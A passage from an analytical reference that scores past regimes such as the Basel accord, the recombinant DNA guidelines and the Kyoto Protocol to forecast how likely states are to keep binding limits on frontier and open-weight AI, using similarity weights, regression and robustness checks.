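Competition between banks made a common rule attractive. Under an 8% capital requirement, a bank with $8 million of capital can make $100 million of ordinary company loans. A foreign rival with the same capital can make $200 million if its government requires only 4%. Britain and the United States had introduced formal minimums in 1981, so their banks had good reason to want foreign banks to face them too. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists the removal of such competitive inequalities among the accord's aims. Private firms score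 0.5. Distributional stakes also score 0.5, because countries with thinly capitalised banks had more to lose, but only in money.

Bank capital has no military use, so dual use scores 0. Verifiability scores 0.5 because the big banks are easy to locate, but judging their capital requires access to their books. A home regulator can inspect those books without publishing customers' secrets.

Pace scores 1, higher than in any of the security regimes. A rule written in 1978 would have compared a bank's capital with the loans on its balance sheet. Within a few years banks were taking on large risks through off-balance-sheet guarantees and swaps, and the 1988 accord had to count these explicitly. Someone who thinks regulators could have foreseen such products would choose 0.5.

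Banks kept finding ways around capital rules after the Basel accord of 1988. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the accord's first decade for the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that wrote it, explains how. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of good company loans, which require $8 million of capital. It sells them to a separate company that issues securities to investors, but promises to cover the first $3 million of any losses. The bank now needs only $3 million of capital, even though it still bears most of the risk. Banks also used simpler methods, such as shortening a loan to a bank in certain countries from 13 months to 11, which cut the capital required by four-fifths.

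By March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of securities outstanding from schemes of this kind, not counting mortgages. On average, this equalled more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks had other reasons to sell loans, so not all of this was avoidance. But Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some banks the official ratios were starting to lose their meaning.

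The outcome is "kept", though with less confidence than the word implies. Ten years on, about 100 countries had adopted the Basel accord, and the average ratio at major G-10 banks had risen from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise was due to the accord rather than pressure from investors. The limit weakened without any government having to cheat, and a cap on AI training could weaken similarly as methods improve. A forecaster who would call such weakening a failure can rerun the forecast with Basel's outcome set to 0.

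### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer, and leading researchers stopped certain experiments until they understood the danger. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that the work should resume under restrictions. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976, which mainly banned the most dangerous experiments and allowed others only in secure laboratories. Other countries adopted similar rules.

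Vermeer attributes the success of the original pause to a fairly small group of researchers who shared norms and kept to technical safety questions. There was hardly any industry to object; Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, was founded only in 1976. Private firms score 0 because most of the work took place in universities and institutes that depended on public money, which gave governments an easy way to enforce the rules. Distributional stakes also score 0. Scientists competed to publish first, but no government yet thought the technique would decide which country was ahead.

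Verifiability scores 1 because the method would have been as hard to police as germ weapons. Pace also scores 1, because a rule on genetic experiments written in 1970 would not have covered the most important one, which came within three years.

Vermeer classes genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar as not dual-use. A score of 0.5 fits the scale better, because a weapons laboratory could use the same methods as a medical one, but few laboratories of any kind used them in 1975. The five scientists the Soviet Union sent to Asilomar joined the consensus, but its secret weapons programme later used genetic engineering.

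The guidelines count as kept because they were still in force in 1986 and researchers doing open work were following them. By then, regulators had loosened them considerably, exempting most routine experiments as evidence built up that the early fears were exaggerated. Relaxing a rule by agreement doesn't break it, but nobody knows whether researchers would have kept following the guidelines if the danger had turned out to be real and the forbidden experiments profitable.

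Later events suggest that the small community mattered a lot. By the time scientists could edit the genes of human embryos, far more people and money were involved, and the questions were ethical as well as technical. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in breach of his own country's rules. Leading researchers then disagreed about whether a global moratorium would help. AI already resembles that later period more than it does 1975. Vermeer notes that when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, even many of the call's signatories ignored it.

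### Why Internet governance drops out

People who favour light regulation of AI often point to the Internet, and Vermeer includes it among his four precedents. The American government paid for much of the early research and then deliberately left control to others, handing the main network to private operators in 1995. Engineers still set the technical standards by circulating open proposals. The body that maintains many of these standards is independent enough to have once refused an American request to change them so officials could intercept messages more easily.

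The Internet standards are a success by most measures, but they have no ten-year outcome to score. They describe how machines can exchange data, and a company that ignores them mainly cuts itself off from the network. No government agreed to give anything up, so a judge in 2005 would have had no ban or cap to check. Counting the Internet as "kept" would raise the record from seven regimes in ten to eight in eleven without adding any evidence about restraint.

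The Chicago Convention stays in the comparison, although it too consists largely of technical standards, because its members accepted a binding rule against flying scheduled services into each other's airspace without permission. A state could break that rule, and others would notice. Vermeer recommends the Internet's model only for AI that poses minimal risks, and governments would be unlikely to negotiate a binding limit on such AI.

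### Markets without military rivalry

| | Dual use | Verifiability | Private firms | Pace | Distributional stakes | Ten-year outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Kept |
| Kyoto Protocol | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Broken |
| Chicago Convention | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Kept |
| Basel accord | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Kept |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Kept |
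| Frontier AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Open-weight AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |

In four of these cases the limit worked through companies, whose commercial interests could strengthen or weaken it. DuPont's pursuit of profit helped governments tighten the ozone rules, while banks weakened the capital rule in pursuit of theirs. Arms treaties offer little evidence about this effect. Lippert observed that states shift money into weapons a treaty doesn't cover, but under Basel every large bank had a reason to look for gaps, and each new method became cheaper as others copied it. AI developers under a cap would have a similar incentive.

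The civilian regimes involved little or no military rivalry. None scores 1 on distributional stakes, and no party had to fear that a neighbour would cheat and win a war. That may be part of the reason states kept four of the five civilian limits but only three of the five security limits. Frontier AI scores 1 on both pace and distributional stakes, and none of the ten regimes does. Evidence about the two difficulties therefore has to come from different precedents, and there is no record of what happens when they occur together.

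The Basel accord is the nearest civilian case to frontier AI, at a distance of 1.5. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention, at 1, is nearer. Basel matches frontier AI on verifiability, private firms and pace, and would still be the nearest civilian case, at 2, if its pace score fell to 0.5. The Montreal Protocol, the Chicago Convention and the recombinant DNA guidelines are at 2.5, and Kyoto is at 3. The Montreal Protocol, which hopeful commentators often cite, is thus a fairly distant precedent, mainly because the chemicals it covered had no military importance and hardly changed.

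Basel and the recombinant DNA guidelines are each at a distance of 2 from open-weight AI, followed by Kyoto at 2.5 and the other two at 3. The encryption controls are much closer, at 0.5. The DNA guidelines match open-weight AI on verifiability and pace, and would be the single nearest civilian case if Basel's pace score were lower. But they governed a small profession that relied on public grants, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model.

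## Turning the scores into weights and a forecast

The Chemical Weapons Convention is at a distance of 1 from frontier AI and the Kyoto Protocol is at 3, so the convention should count for more in a forecast. How much more is a separate judgment, which the procedure below expresses as a single number, λ (lambda), that anyone can change.

### The procedure

Start with the distance. For each feature, take the gap between the regime's score and AI's, ignoring the sign, and multiply it by the weight given to that feature:

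distance = sum over features of (feature weight × |regime's score − AI's score|).

The distances in the earlier sections used a feature weight of 1 throughout. Each regime's similarity weight is then

exp(−λ × distance) ÷ the total of exp(−λ × distance) over all regimes,

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 100%. The forecast is the sum of the weights of the regimes that states kept.

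λ controls how quickly a regime loses influence as its distance grows. If λ is 0, every regime has the same weight and the forecast is the plain base rate. If λ is 0.5, each extra point of distance multiplies a regime's weight by 0.61, and if λ is 1, by 0.37. With a large λ, only the nearest case matters. At λ = 5, for example, the Chemical Weapons Convention would have 91% of the weight in a forecast for frontier AI.

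Concentrating the weight on a few regimes makes the forecast rely on fewer cases. The effective number of cases measures this loss, and is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten equal weights give 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1²) = 10, and a single regime with all the weight gives 1. Weights of 80% and 20%, like those in the example of two invented regimes, give 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. The measure comes from survey statistics. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to analysing gravitational-wave data, traces it to Kish's 1965 work on how unequal weights reduce precision.

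### A small example from RAND's table

In a study for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer marked four technologies yes or no on four characteristics. The resulting table is small enough to work through by hand. The version below turns yes into 1, no into 0, and Vermeer's description of the Internet's barriers to entry, "decreasing over time", into 0.5.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
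|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dual use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High barriers to competing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Controllable physical assets | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If AI is risky, dual-use, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can control, it scores 1 on all four. Its distance is then 0 from nuclear technology, 1.5 from the Internet, and 2 from each of the others. With λ = 1, the four exponentials are 1, 0.223, 0.135 and 0.135, and they total 1.494. Nuclear technology's weight is therefore 1 ÷ 1.494, or 67%. If AI is instead cheap to develop and leaves nothing physical to control, it scores 1, 1, 0, 0, and most of the weight moves to encryption.

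| AI's scores | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 9% | 2.1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10% | 6% | 74% | 10% | 1.8 |

These weights are this reference's calculation, not RAND's. Vermeer gave AI no scores in the table and did not weight the four cases.

Here a 1 for controllable assets marks an easier problem, whereas in the scores used elsewhere in this reference 1 always marks the harder one. This doesn't affect the distances, because reversing every score on a feature, including AI's, leaves the gaps the same. The formula therefore doesn't account for which score marks the harder problem.

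The second profile gives encryption 74% of the weight, which seems to conflict with Vermeer's advice. For AI that is accessible but may be very dangerous, Vermeer suggests a model like the one for genetic engineering and urges caution about the encryption model. But Vermeer was asking which arrangement governments should copy, while a similarity weight indicates which history they should expect to repeat. If a close precedent failed, governments have a reason to try something else.

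With so few cases and features, a single entry can change the weights a lot. If Vermeer's dual-use entry for genetic engineering were "yes" instead of "no", genetic engineering's weight in the first row would rise from 9% to 21% and nuclear technology's would fall to 58%. The example can't produce a forecast, because the Internet has no ten-year outcome.

### The ten regimes

The ten regimes have outcomes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is at a distance of 1 from frontier AI, so with λ = 0.5 its exponential is exp(−0.5), or 0.607. The ten exponentials total 3.552, so the Convention's weight is 0.607 ÷ 3.552, or 17.1%. The table gives the same calculation for every regime, with all feature weights equal to 1.

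| Regime | Outcome | Distance from frontier AI | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 1 | Distance from open-weight AI | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Kept | 1 | 17.1% | 26.8% | 1.5 | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Basel accord | Kept | 1.5 | 13.3% | 16.2% | 2 | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Kept | 2 | 10.4% | 9.8% | 3.5 | 5.0% | 1.9% |
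| Biological Weapons Convention | Broken | 2 | 10.4% | 9.8% | 1.5 | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Encryption export controls | Broken | 2 | 10.4% | 9.8% | 0.5 | 22.2% | 39.0% |
| US-Soviet limits of 1972 | Kept | 2.5 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 4 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Montreal Protocol | Kept | 2.5 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Chicago Convention | Kept | 2.5 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Kept | 2.5 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 2 | 10.5% | 8.7% |
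| Kyoto Protocol | Broken | 3 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5 | 8.2% | 5.3% |

The quickest way to get the forecast is to subtract the weights of the three broken regimes from 100%. For frontier AI at λ = 0.5, those weights add up to 10.4 + 10.4 + 6.3 = 27.1%, which leaves a forecast of 73%.

| λ | Frontier AI: forecast | Frontier AI: effective number | Open-weight AI: forecast | Open-weight AI: effective number |
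|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10 | 70% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 | 56% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 77% | 7.0 | 41% | 4.7 |

Weighting hardly changes the forecast for frontier AI. The two regimes most similar to it held, but two of the three next most similar failed, and these mostly offset each other. The 73% comes almost entirely from states having kept seven of the ten limits. The weights matter much more for open-weight AI, mainly because the encryption controls, which are very similar to it, failed. Every figure assumes that a binding limit has already taken effect.

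None of these percentages is precise. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, explains that the standard error of a weighted estimate shrinks with the square root of the effective number. If the ten regimes were independent draws, the standard error at λ = 0.5 would be about 15 percentage points for frontier AI and 18 for open-weight AI. But the United States led or joined negotiations on nearly all of them, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting surveys, also notes that Kish's approach to calculating the effective number assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption does not hold for open-weight AI, because two of the three nearest regimes failed.

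### Why a weighted average

A forecaster could combine past cases in many other ways, so the formula needs some justification. The main one is a theorem in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005). The paper gives the example of a doctor who has to tell a patient the odds of a treatment working. The doctor would like to count only past patients who were identical to this one, but there may be few or none. Counting all past patients equally would ignore differences in age and health. Similarity weights allow anything between these extremes by counting the more similar patients more heavily.

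The theorem starts from how someone's probabilities change as cases accumulate. It rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which is harmless if each case's description includes anything relevant about its date. The second and more important assumption, called concatenation, is that if one set of cases leads to one forecast and a second set leads to another, the two sets together must lead to a forecast somewhere between them. Apart from a technical exception, anyone whose probabilities always behave this way is in effect taking a similarity-weighted average.

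At λ = 0.5, frontier AI has a 63% chance with the five security regimes alone, 86% with the five civilian regimes alone, and 73% with all ten.

The theorem covers only questions with at least three possible outcomes, and "kept or broken" has two. However, *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) derives the same kind of average for a single number from similar assumptions. Another solution is to split the failures into two kinds, which is worth doing anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention failed through cheating, while the encryption controls and the Kyoto caps were abandoned or expired. With three outcomes, frontier AI at λ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of a limit that holds, a 10% chance of one that fails through cheating and a 17% chance of one that lapses. For open-weight AI the figures are 56%, 13% and 30%. Seven regimes had limits that held and two had limits that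 lapsed. The original proof allowed regimes to share an outcome but did not address that case. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Wang, 2019), a comment with the same main title, extended the result to it.

Billot and colleagues intended the formula for large databases, and ten regimes is a small database. They acknowledge that with a single past case, the formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%. The theorem also doesn't specify how to measure similarity, which they regard as an empirical question.

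The exponential has a separate justification in *Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function* (Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2004), which shows that it follows from five conditions on how predictions behave. The most important condition is that if all the cases lie in the same direction from the new case, moving them all further away by the same amount must not change the prediction.

Under that condition, the weights and the forecast would not change if all ten regimes were two points further from AI, even though every precedent would be worse. A forecast should therefore include the distance to its nearest case, which is 1 for frontier AI and 0.5 for open-weight AI. An alternative to the exponential is 1 ÷ (1 + distance), which Gilboa and colleagues also consider natural. It gives 72% for frontier AI and 60% for open-weight AI, close to the results at λ = 0.5.

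### Setting the feature weights

All five features get equal weight, which may seem crude because the case for verifiability is much stronger than the case for private firms. The best-known defence of crude weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Dawes, a psychologist, compared ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades by adding up several measurements. He called a model "proper" if its weights were statistically optimal for the data, and "improper" if they came from intuition, chance or a decision to weight everything equally.

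Equal weights did surprisingly well in predicting the performance of graduate students at the University of Oregon. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings professors later gave the students. The correlation was 0.38 for regression weights estimated on part of the data and tested on the rest, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings, measured on a smaller group of students.

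The comparison with expert weights is the most useful one here. In five studies, Dawes and a colleague worked out the weights that judges were implicitly using and put them in a formula. The formula beat the judges every time because it applied the weights consistently. But equal weights beat the judges' weights in all five studies, and even random weights, with only their signs fixed in advance, did about as well as the judges' on average. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which variables to consider but bad at combining them.

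One reason is that predictions change little when weights move moderately away from the best values, a property called a "flat maximum". Dawes notes that if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80.

The ten-regime forecast also changes little. Suppose a forecaster doubles the weights on verifiability and distributional stakes, the two features with the strongest grounding in theory, and rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 5. At λ = 0.5, the forecast for frontier AI moves from 73% to 74%, and the forecast for open-weight AI from 56% to 55%. The rescaling is necessary because doubling every feature weight would have the same effect as doubling λ.

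Equal weights make sense only if the features are on comparable scales. Dawes standardised his variables first, since adding a test score in the hundreds to a grade average below 4 would be meaningless. The five features here all run from 0 to 1, and their standard deviations across the ten regimes are between 0.32 and 0.42, so standardising them would change little.

A forecaster can also learn the weights from the cases, usually by leaving out one regime at a time, predicting its outcome from the rest, and keeping the weights with the smallest errors. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, show that this works well with many observations and few features. With many features and few observations, very different sets of weights are likely to fit about equally well. They contrast the boiling of water, which anyone can repeat at will, with the success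 of revolutions, where there are few cases and scholars keep proposing new variables. Forecasting treaties is much more like forecasting revolutions. In an earlier version of their work, *Second-Order Induction* (2018), they also point out that an extra feature can make these predictions worse, because it leaves each case with fewer close neighbours.

Equal weights are the better default for ten regimes. Anyone with a strong reason to use other weights should write them down before calculating the forecast.

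### Choosing λ

The evidence from the two regime databases supports giving each regime in the more similar half about twice the weight of each regime in the less similar half, and at most three times the weight. The table shows the average ratio for each λ.

| λ | Frontier AI | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |

A λ of 0.5 stays within the limit for both kinds of AI. A λ of 1 is defensible for frontier AI but far too large for open-weight AI, so the 41% forecast gives the features more influence than the evidence supports. The same λ has a larger effect for open-weight AI because its distances range from 0.5 to 4, while frontier AI's range only from 1 to 3.

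A stricter forecaster could fix the ratio instead of λ. A two-to-one ratio requires a λ of about 0.73 for frontier AI and 0.40 for open-weight AI, and gives forecasts of 75% and 59% respectively. These forecasts are close enough to those at λ = 0.5 that the simpler rule of fixing λ is adequate.

### Shrinking towards the equal-weight average

A forecaster may think that a resemblance on these five features matters a lot if it matters at all, but doubt that it does. Lowering λ is one way to express this doubt. Another is to calculate the forecast with a higher λ and then move it part of the way back towards the plain base rate:

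shrunk forecast = *k* × weighted forecast + (1 − *k*) × equal-weight forecast.

The number *k* runs from 0 to 1. It can be read as the probability that the features really do separate limits that hold from limits that fail, in roughly the way the weights assume. If they don't, the equal-weight average is the better guide. With λ = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the results are:

- frontier AI: (0.5 × 77%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 73%;
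- open-weight AI: (0.5 × 41%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 56%.

These forecasts match, to the nearest point, the unshrunk forecasts at λ = 0.5. A small λ and a small *k* have much the same effect, so someone who has already lowered λ because the evidence is weak should not also shrink the result for that reason.

Shrinking is easy to explain and to argue about. A colleague who thinks the features are worthless can set *k* to 0 and see that the forecast becomes 70% for both kinds of AI. However, shrinking does not protect against a misleading base rate. If the ten regimes are an unusually successful group, it moves the forecast towards the wrong number.

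### Estimating each feature's effect directly

The main alternative to weighting is regression, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that a limit holds and then applies those effects to AI. Its great advantage is that it can follow a trend. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which past observations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. Most people would expect 6 next, but a weighted average of the five can never exceed 5. The concatenation assumption causes this problem, because the trend appears only when someone looks at all the cases together.

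The same thing could happen with treaties. Suppose states kept 90% of limits on easy problems, which score 0 for difficulty, and 60% of limits on moderate ones, which score 0.5. AI scores 1, so a straight line through the two groups predicts that states would keep 30% of limits on AI. If the groups are of equal size, similarity weights with λ = 1 predict 71%, and no value of λ can bring the forecast below 60%.

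Frontier AI is close to this situation. Six of the ten regimes differ from it only in ways that made their problems easier: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Basel accord, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 limits, the Montreal Protocol and the Chicago Convention. States kept all six. Each of the other four was harder than frontier AI on at least one feature, and three of them failed. The formula gives the Montreal Protocol less weight because it is far from AI, but doesn't account for the protocol's problem being easier, so the remaining weight still counts fully as evidence of success.

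Regression would correct this if there were enough cases. Dawes reports that it needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before its weights do better than equal weights on new data. His own examples fit this rule fairly well. Regression did clearly better than equal weights in a study of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 predictors, and slightly worse in a study of 90 students with 10. With five features, regression would need 75 to 100 regimes.

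Running the regression on the ten regimes anyway shows what goes wrong. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, gives

chance kept = 1.357 − 0.153 × dual use − 0.675 × verifiability − 0.540 × private firms + 0.243 × pace − 0.220 × distributional stakes.

The forecasts are 62% for frontier AI and 12% for open-weight AI. The frontier figure looks sensible, but the equation behind it implies that rapid change helps a limit survive, because the two regimes with the fastest-moving subjects both held. The frontier forecast is also very sensitive to single outcomes. It falls from 62% to 11% if Basel's doubtful outcome changes to "broken". If the Montreal Protocol had failed, the forecast would rise to 117%, which is impossible. With similarity weights at λ = 0.5, changing Basel's outcome lowers the forecast by Basel's weight, 13 points, and the failure of any regime can only lower the forecast.

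With a small sample, Dawes would add up the features with equal weights and use the total as a single measure of difficulty. His evidence supports this more directly than it supports equal weights in a distance measure, because his models were sums in which the direction of each predictor's effect was known. A total is a poor way to find similar cases, but it can reveal a trend. The regimes' totals run from 1.5 to 4, and only the encryption controls reach 4. Frontier AI also totals 4, and open-weight AI totals 4.5.

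A straight line fitted to the ten totals gives frontier AI a 17% chance of success and open-weight AI almost none. These estimates are too pessimistic to accept as they are. The standard error for frontier AI is about 32 points, and the line implies a correlation of −0.55 between difficulty and success, much stronger than any in the two databases. Hindsight in the scoring may also have strengthened this correlation. Replacing it with −0.27, the database's correlation between malignity and compliance, gives 44% for frontier AI and 36% for open-weight AI.

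Similarity weights are still the better starting point because they are stable and anyone can trace a forecast back to particular regimes. But 73% is probably too high for frontier AI, since it depends so heavily on limits that were easier to keep. A forecaster who trusted the weights and the gentler line equally would estimate 58% for frontier AI and 46% for open-weight AI.

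## Testing the weights, and objections to the method

The forecasts of 73% for frontier AI and 56% for open-weight AI are based on sixty feature scores and ten outcomes. The person who assigned the scores already knew how every regime had turned out. Four checks test how much the forecasts depend on that person's judgment, on a single case, or on luck. The results below use λ = 0.5 unless stated otherwise. Like the weights, they are this reference's own calculations.

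### Scoring without knowing the outcome

To test for hindsight, a forecaster can ask several people to score each regime from a short description that omits its name and outcome. If people who know the outcomes rate the failed regimes as harder problems than the blind scorers do, hindsight has biased their scores. This test matters most for the encryption controls, which failed and have the highest total of the ten regimes, at 4.

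Disguising a famous treaty is difficult. Green and Armstrong faced the same problem in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), when they asked experts to predict how real but disguised conflicts had ended. According to their 2004 working paper on the study, they asked each expert whether they recognised the conflict, and discarded the eight responses that identified one correctly. Blind scorers of treaties could answer the same question.

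AI models could do the scoring cheaply, but the cases would still need to be disguised. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang 2026) gave four AI agents identical invented data under different labels. In one task, the agents used 843 records of historical analogues, expert assessments and simulations to decide whether an attacker had a better than even chance of decisive success. The true chance was 58% under every label, but the agents answered yes most often when the states were labelled Turkey and Cyprus, less often when they had no names, and least often when they were labelled China and Taiwan.

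The forecaster should publish the scorers' disagreements as well as their averages, because half a point can change the forecast. Raising frontier AI's verifiability score from 0.5 to 1 lowers its forecast from 73% to 66%. Disagreement about outcomes affects the forecast more. The chemical weapons ban, the Basel accord and the US-Soviet limits of 1972 all count as kept, with some doubt. If the judges called all three broken, the forecast for frontier AI would fall to 35%. A separate group should therefore judge outcomes without seeing the scores.

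### Leaving out one regime or one feature

If removing one regime or feature changes a forecast by more than about ten points, the forecast depends heavily on that item, and the forecaster should say so. After removing a feature, the forecaster gives the other four a weight of 1.25 each to keep the total at 5.

| Check | Frontier AI | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|
| All regimes and features | 73% | 56% |
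| Dropping one regime | 67% to 81% | 47% to 70% |
| Dropping one feature | 70% to 78% | 50% to 59% |
| Merging dual use and verifiability | 75% | 58% |

The open-weight forecast depends most on the encryption controls. Removing them raises the forecast from 56% to 70%, and a forecaster who thinks export controls provide little evidence about promises between rivals should use the higher figure.

The forecasts depend less on the choice of features than on the choice of regimes. The largest changes come from dropping dual use, which raises the frontier forecast to 78%, and dropping pace, which lowers the open-weight forecast to 50%. Merging dual use and verifiability changes the forecasts little, so their overlap does not distort the result much.

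Other forecasters have found that the definition of similarity matters more. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026) regrouped American mass transit projects by physical features such as track length and number of stations, instead of official categories like "light rail", and the distributions of cost and delay changed. It recommends that every forecast disclose how much its results depend on the grouping.

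### Predicting each regime from the other nine

The hardest check is to hide one regime's outcome, predict it from the weighted outcomes of the other nine, and repeat this for all ten. The weights fail if these predictions are no more accurate than ones that count the other nine equally.

| Regime | Outcome | Chance of being kept, from the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Kept | 69% |
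| US-Soviet limits of 1972 | Kept | 74% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Broken | 76% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Kept | 60% |
| Encryption export controls | Broken | 69% |
| Montreal Protocol | Kept | 65% |
| Kyoto Protocol | Broken | 82% |
| Chicago Convention | Kept | 72% |
| Basel accord | Kept | 70% |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Kept | 65% |

The method would not have distinguished the limits that held from those that broke. On average, it forecast a 76% chance of success for the three regimes that broke and 68% for the seven that held. This is partly because each regime is hidden when its own outcome is forecast. Hiding a success leaves six successes among the remaining nine regimes (67%), while hiding a failure leaves seven (78%). Equal weights therefore produce an 11-point gap in the wrong direction, which the similarity weights narrow to 8 points.

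The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for kept, 0 for broken), gives a fuller comparison. Lower is better. Equal weights score 0.259, similarity weights score 0.246, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.250. Doubling λ to 1 improves the score only to 0.242. The similarity weights moved the forecast toward the outcome for six regimes and away from it for four, which could easily be luck. The worst miss is Kyoto, because the formula gives heavy weight to the Montreal Protocol, the regime most similar to Kyoto.

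Ten cases are too few to prove the weights useless, but this result gives no reason to make them any more unequal.

### Regimes that share parties and a period

The ten regimes are not independent cases, because most of them share a period or leading states with others. The United States and the Soviet Union led the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 arms limits and the Biological Weapons Convention within a few years of one another. Industrial countries led the work on the Montreal Protocol and the Basel accord in 1987 and 1988. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the encryption controls and the Kyoto Protocol date from the 1990s, after the Cold War. Only the Chicago Convention and the DNA guidelines fall outside these groups. If good relations between the superpowers explain why two of the three earliest arms agreements held, those two successes are closer to one piece of evidence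 than two.

Dropping a whole group of regimes at a time tests for this. If the problem were present, doing so would move the forecast much further than dropping a single regime. For frontier AI, the forecast ranges from 66% to 84%, only a little wider than before, and for open-weight AI from 47% to 71%.

A stricter version counts each group as one case by dividing each regime's weight by the size of its group and rescaling. The effective number of cases for frontier AI then falls from 9.2 to 4.9, and the standard error grows from about 15 percentage points to about 20. The forecasts rise to 81% and 68% because the two regimes that are alone in their groups both held. This rise is a poor reason for optimism, since neither regime did much to restrain military rivals.

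### Do analogies improve forecasts?

None of these checks can show whether comparing cases is a good way to forecast. Green and Armstrong ran the best-known test of this. They gave experts descriptions of eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam, with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts predicted the outcome directly. Others listed similar conflicts, rated how similar each was from 0 to 10, and matched each one's outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

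Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 46% for forecasts based on analogies. Accuracy was 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though this figure covers only 23 forecasts. The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted anyone who couldn't think of an analogy as unaided. The experts in the analogy group may therefore have known more to begin with.

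Green and Armstrong also tested similarity weights in their working paper. Choosing the most common outcome among all 210 analogies was right 40% of the time. Three methods that gave more weight to more similar analogies were right 39% or 40% of the time, so the similarity ratings did not improve on a simple count. Those ratings were overall impressions. Scores on defined features might do better, but nobody has shown that they do.

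The same experiment gives a good reason to follow the formula after scoring. In 22 cases, experts' final forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of these forecasts were right. The researchers' rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time.

Similarity weights have done better in business. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that private-equity investors did better with a whole reference class than with a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which the investors expected a median return of about 50% on a current investment. When they compared it with other investments, they saw that their estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones.

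Lovallo and colleagues also found that similarity-weighted averages predicted film revenues better than regression did. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes such a study of 19 widely released films. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features, and rated how similar the film was to earlier ones. Each forecast was the average of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by those ratings. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression.

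A method that works with many close matches may not work with ten regimes, none of which closely resembles frontier AI. Film studios, by contrast, have many past releases with known revenues, and company accounts are also plentiful. *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* beat popular regression models by matching each firm to others with a similar earnings history.

A later test used government policies, which are closer to treaties. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two schemes in an EU country, one subsidising students' laptops and the other teaching parents about internet safety. Experts who recalled analogies before forecasting had an average error 8.4% smaller than unaided experts, though they did worse on two of the five questions. A panel that exchanged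 anonymous forecasts cut the error by 27%, and five experts who discussed their analogies over dinner cut it by 54.4%. The last figure is weak evidence because all five were highly experienced and they produced only one forecast per question. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

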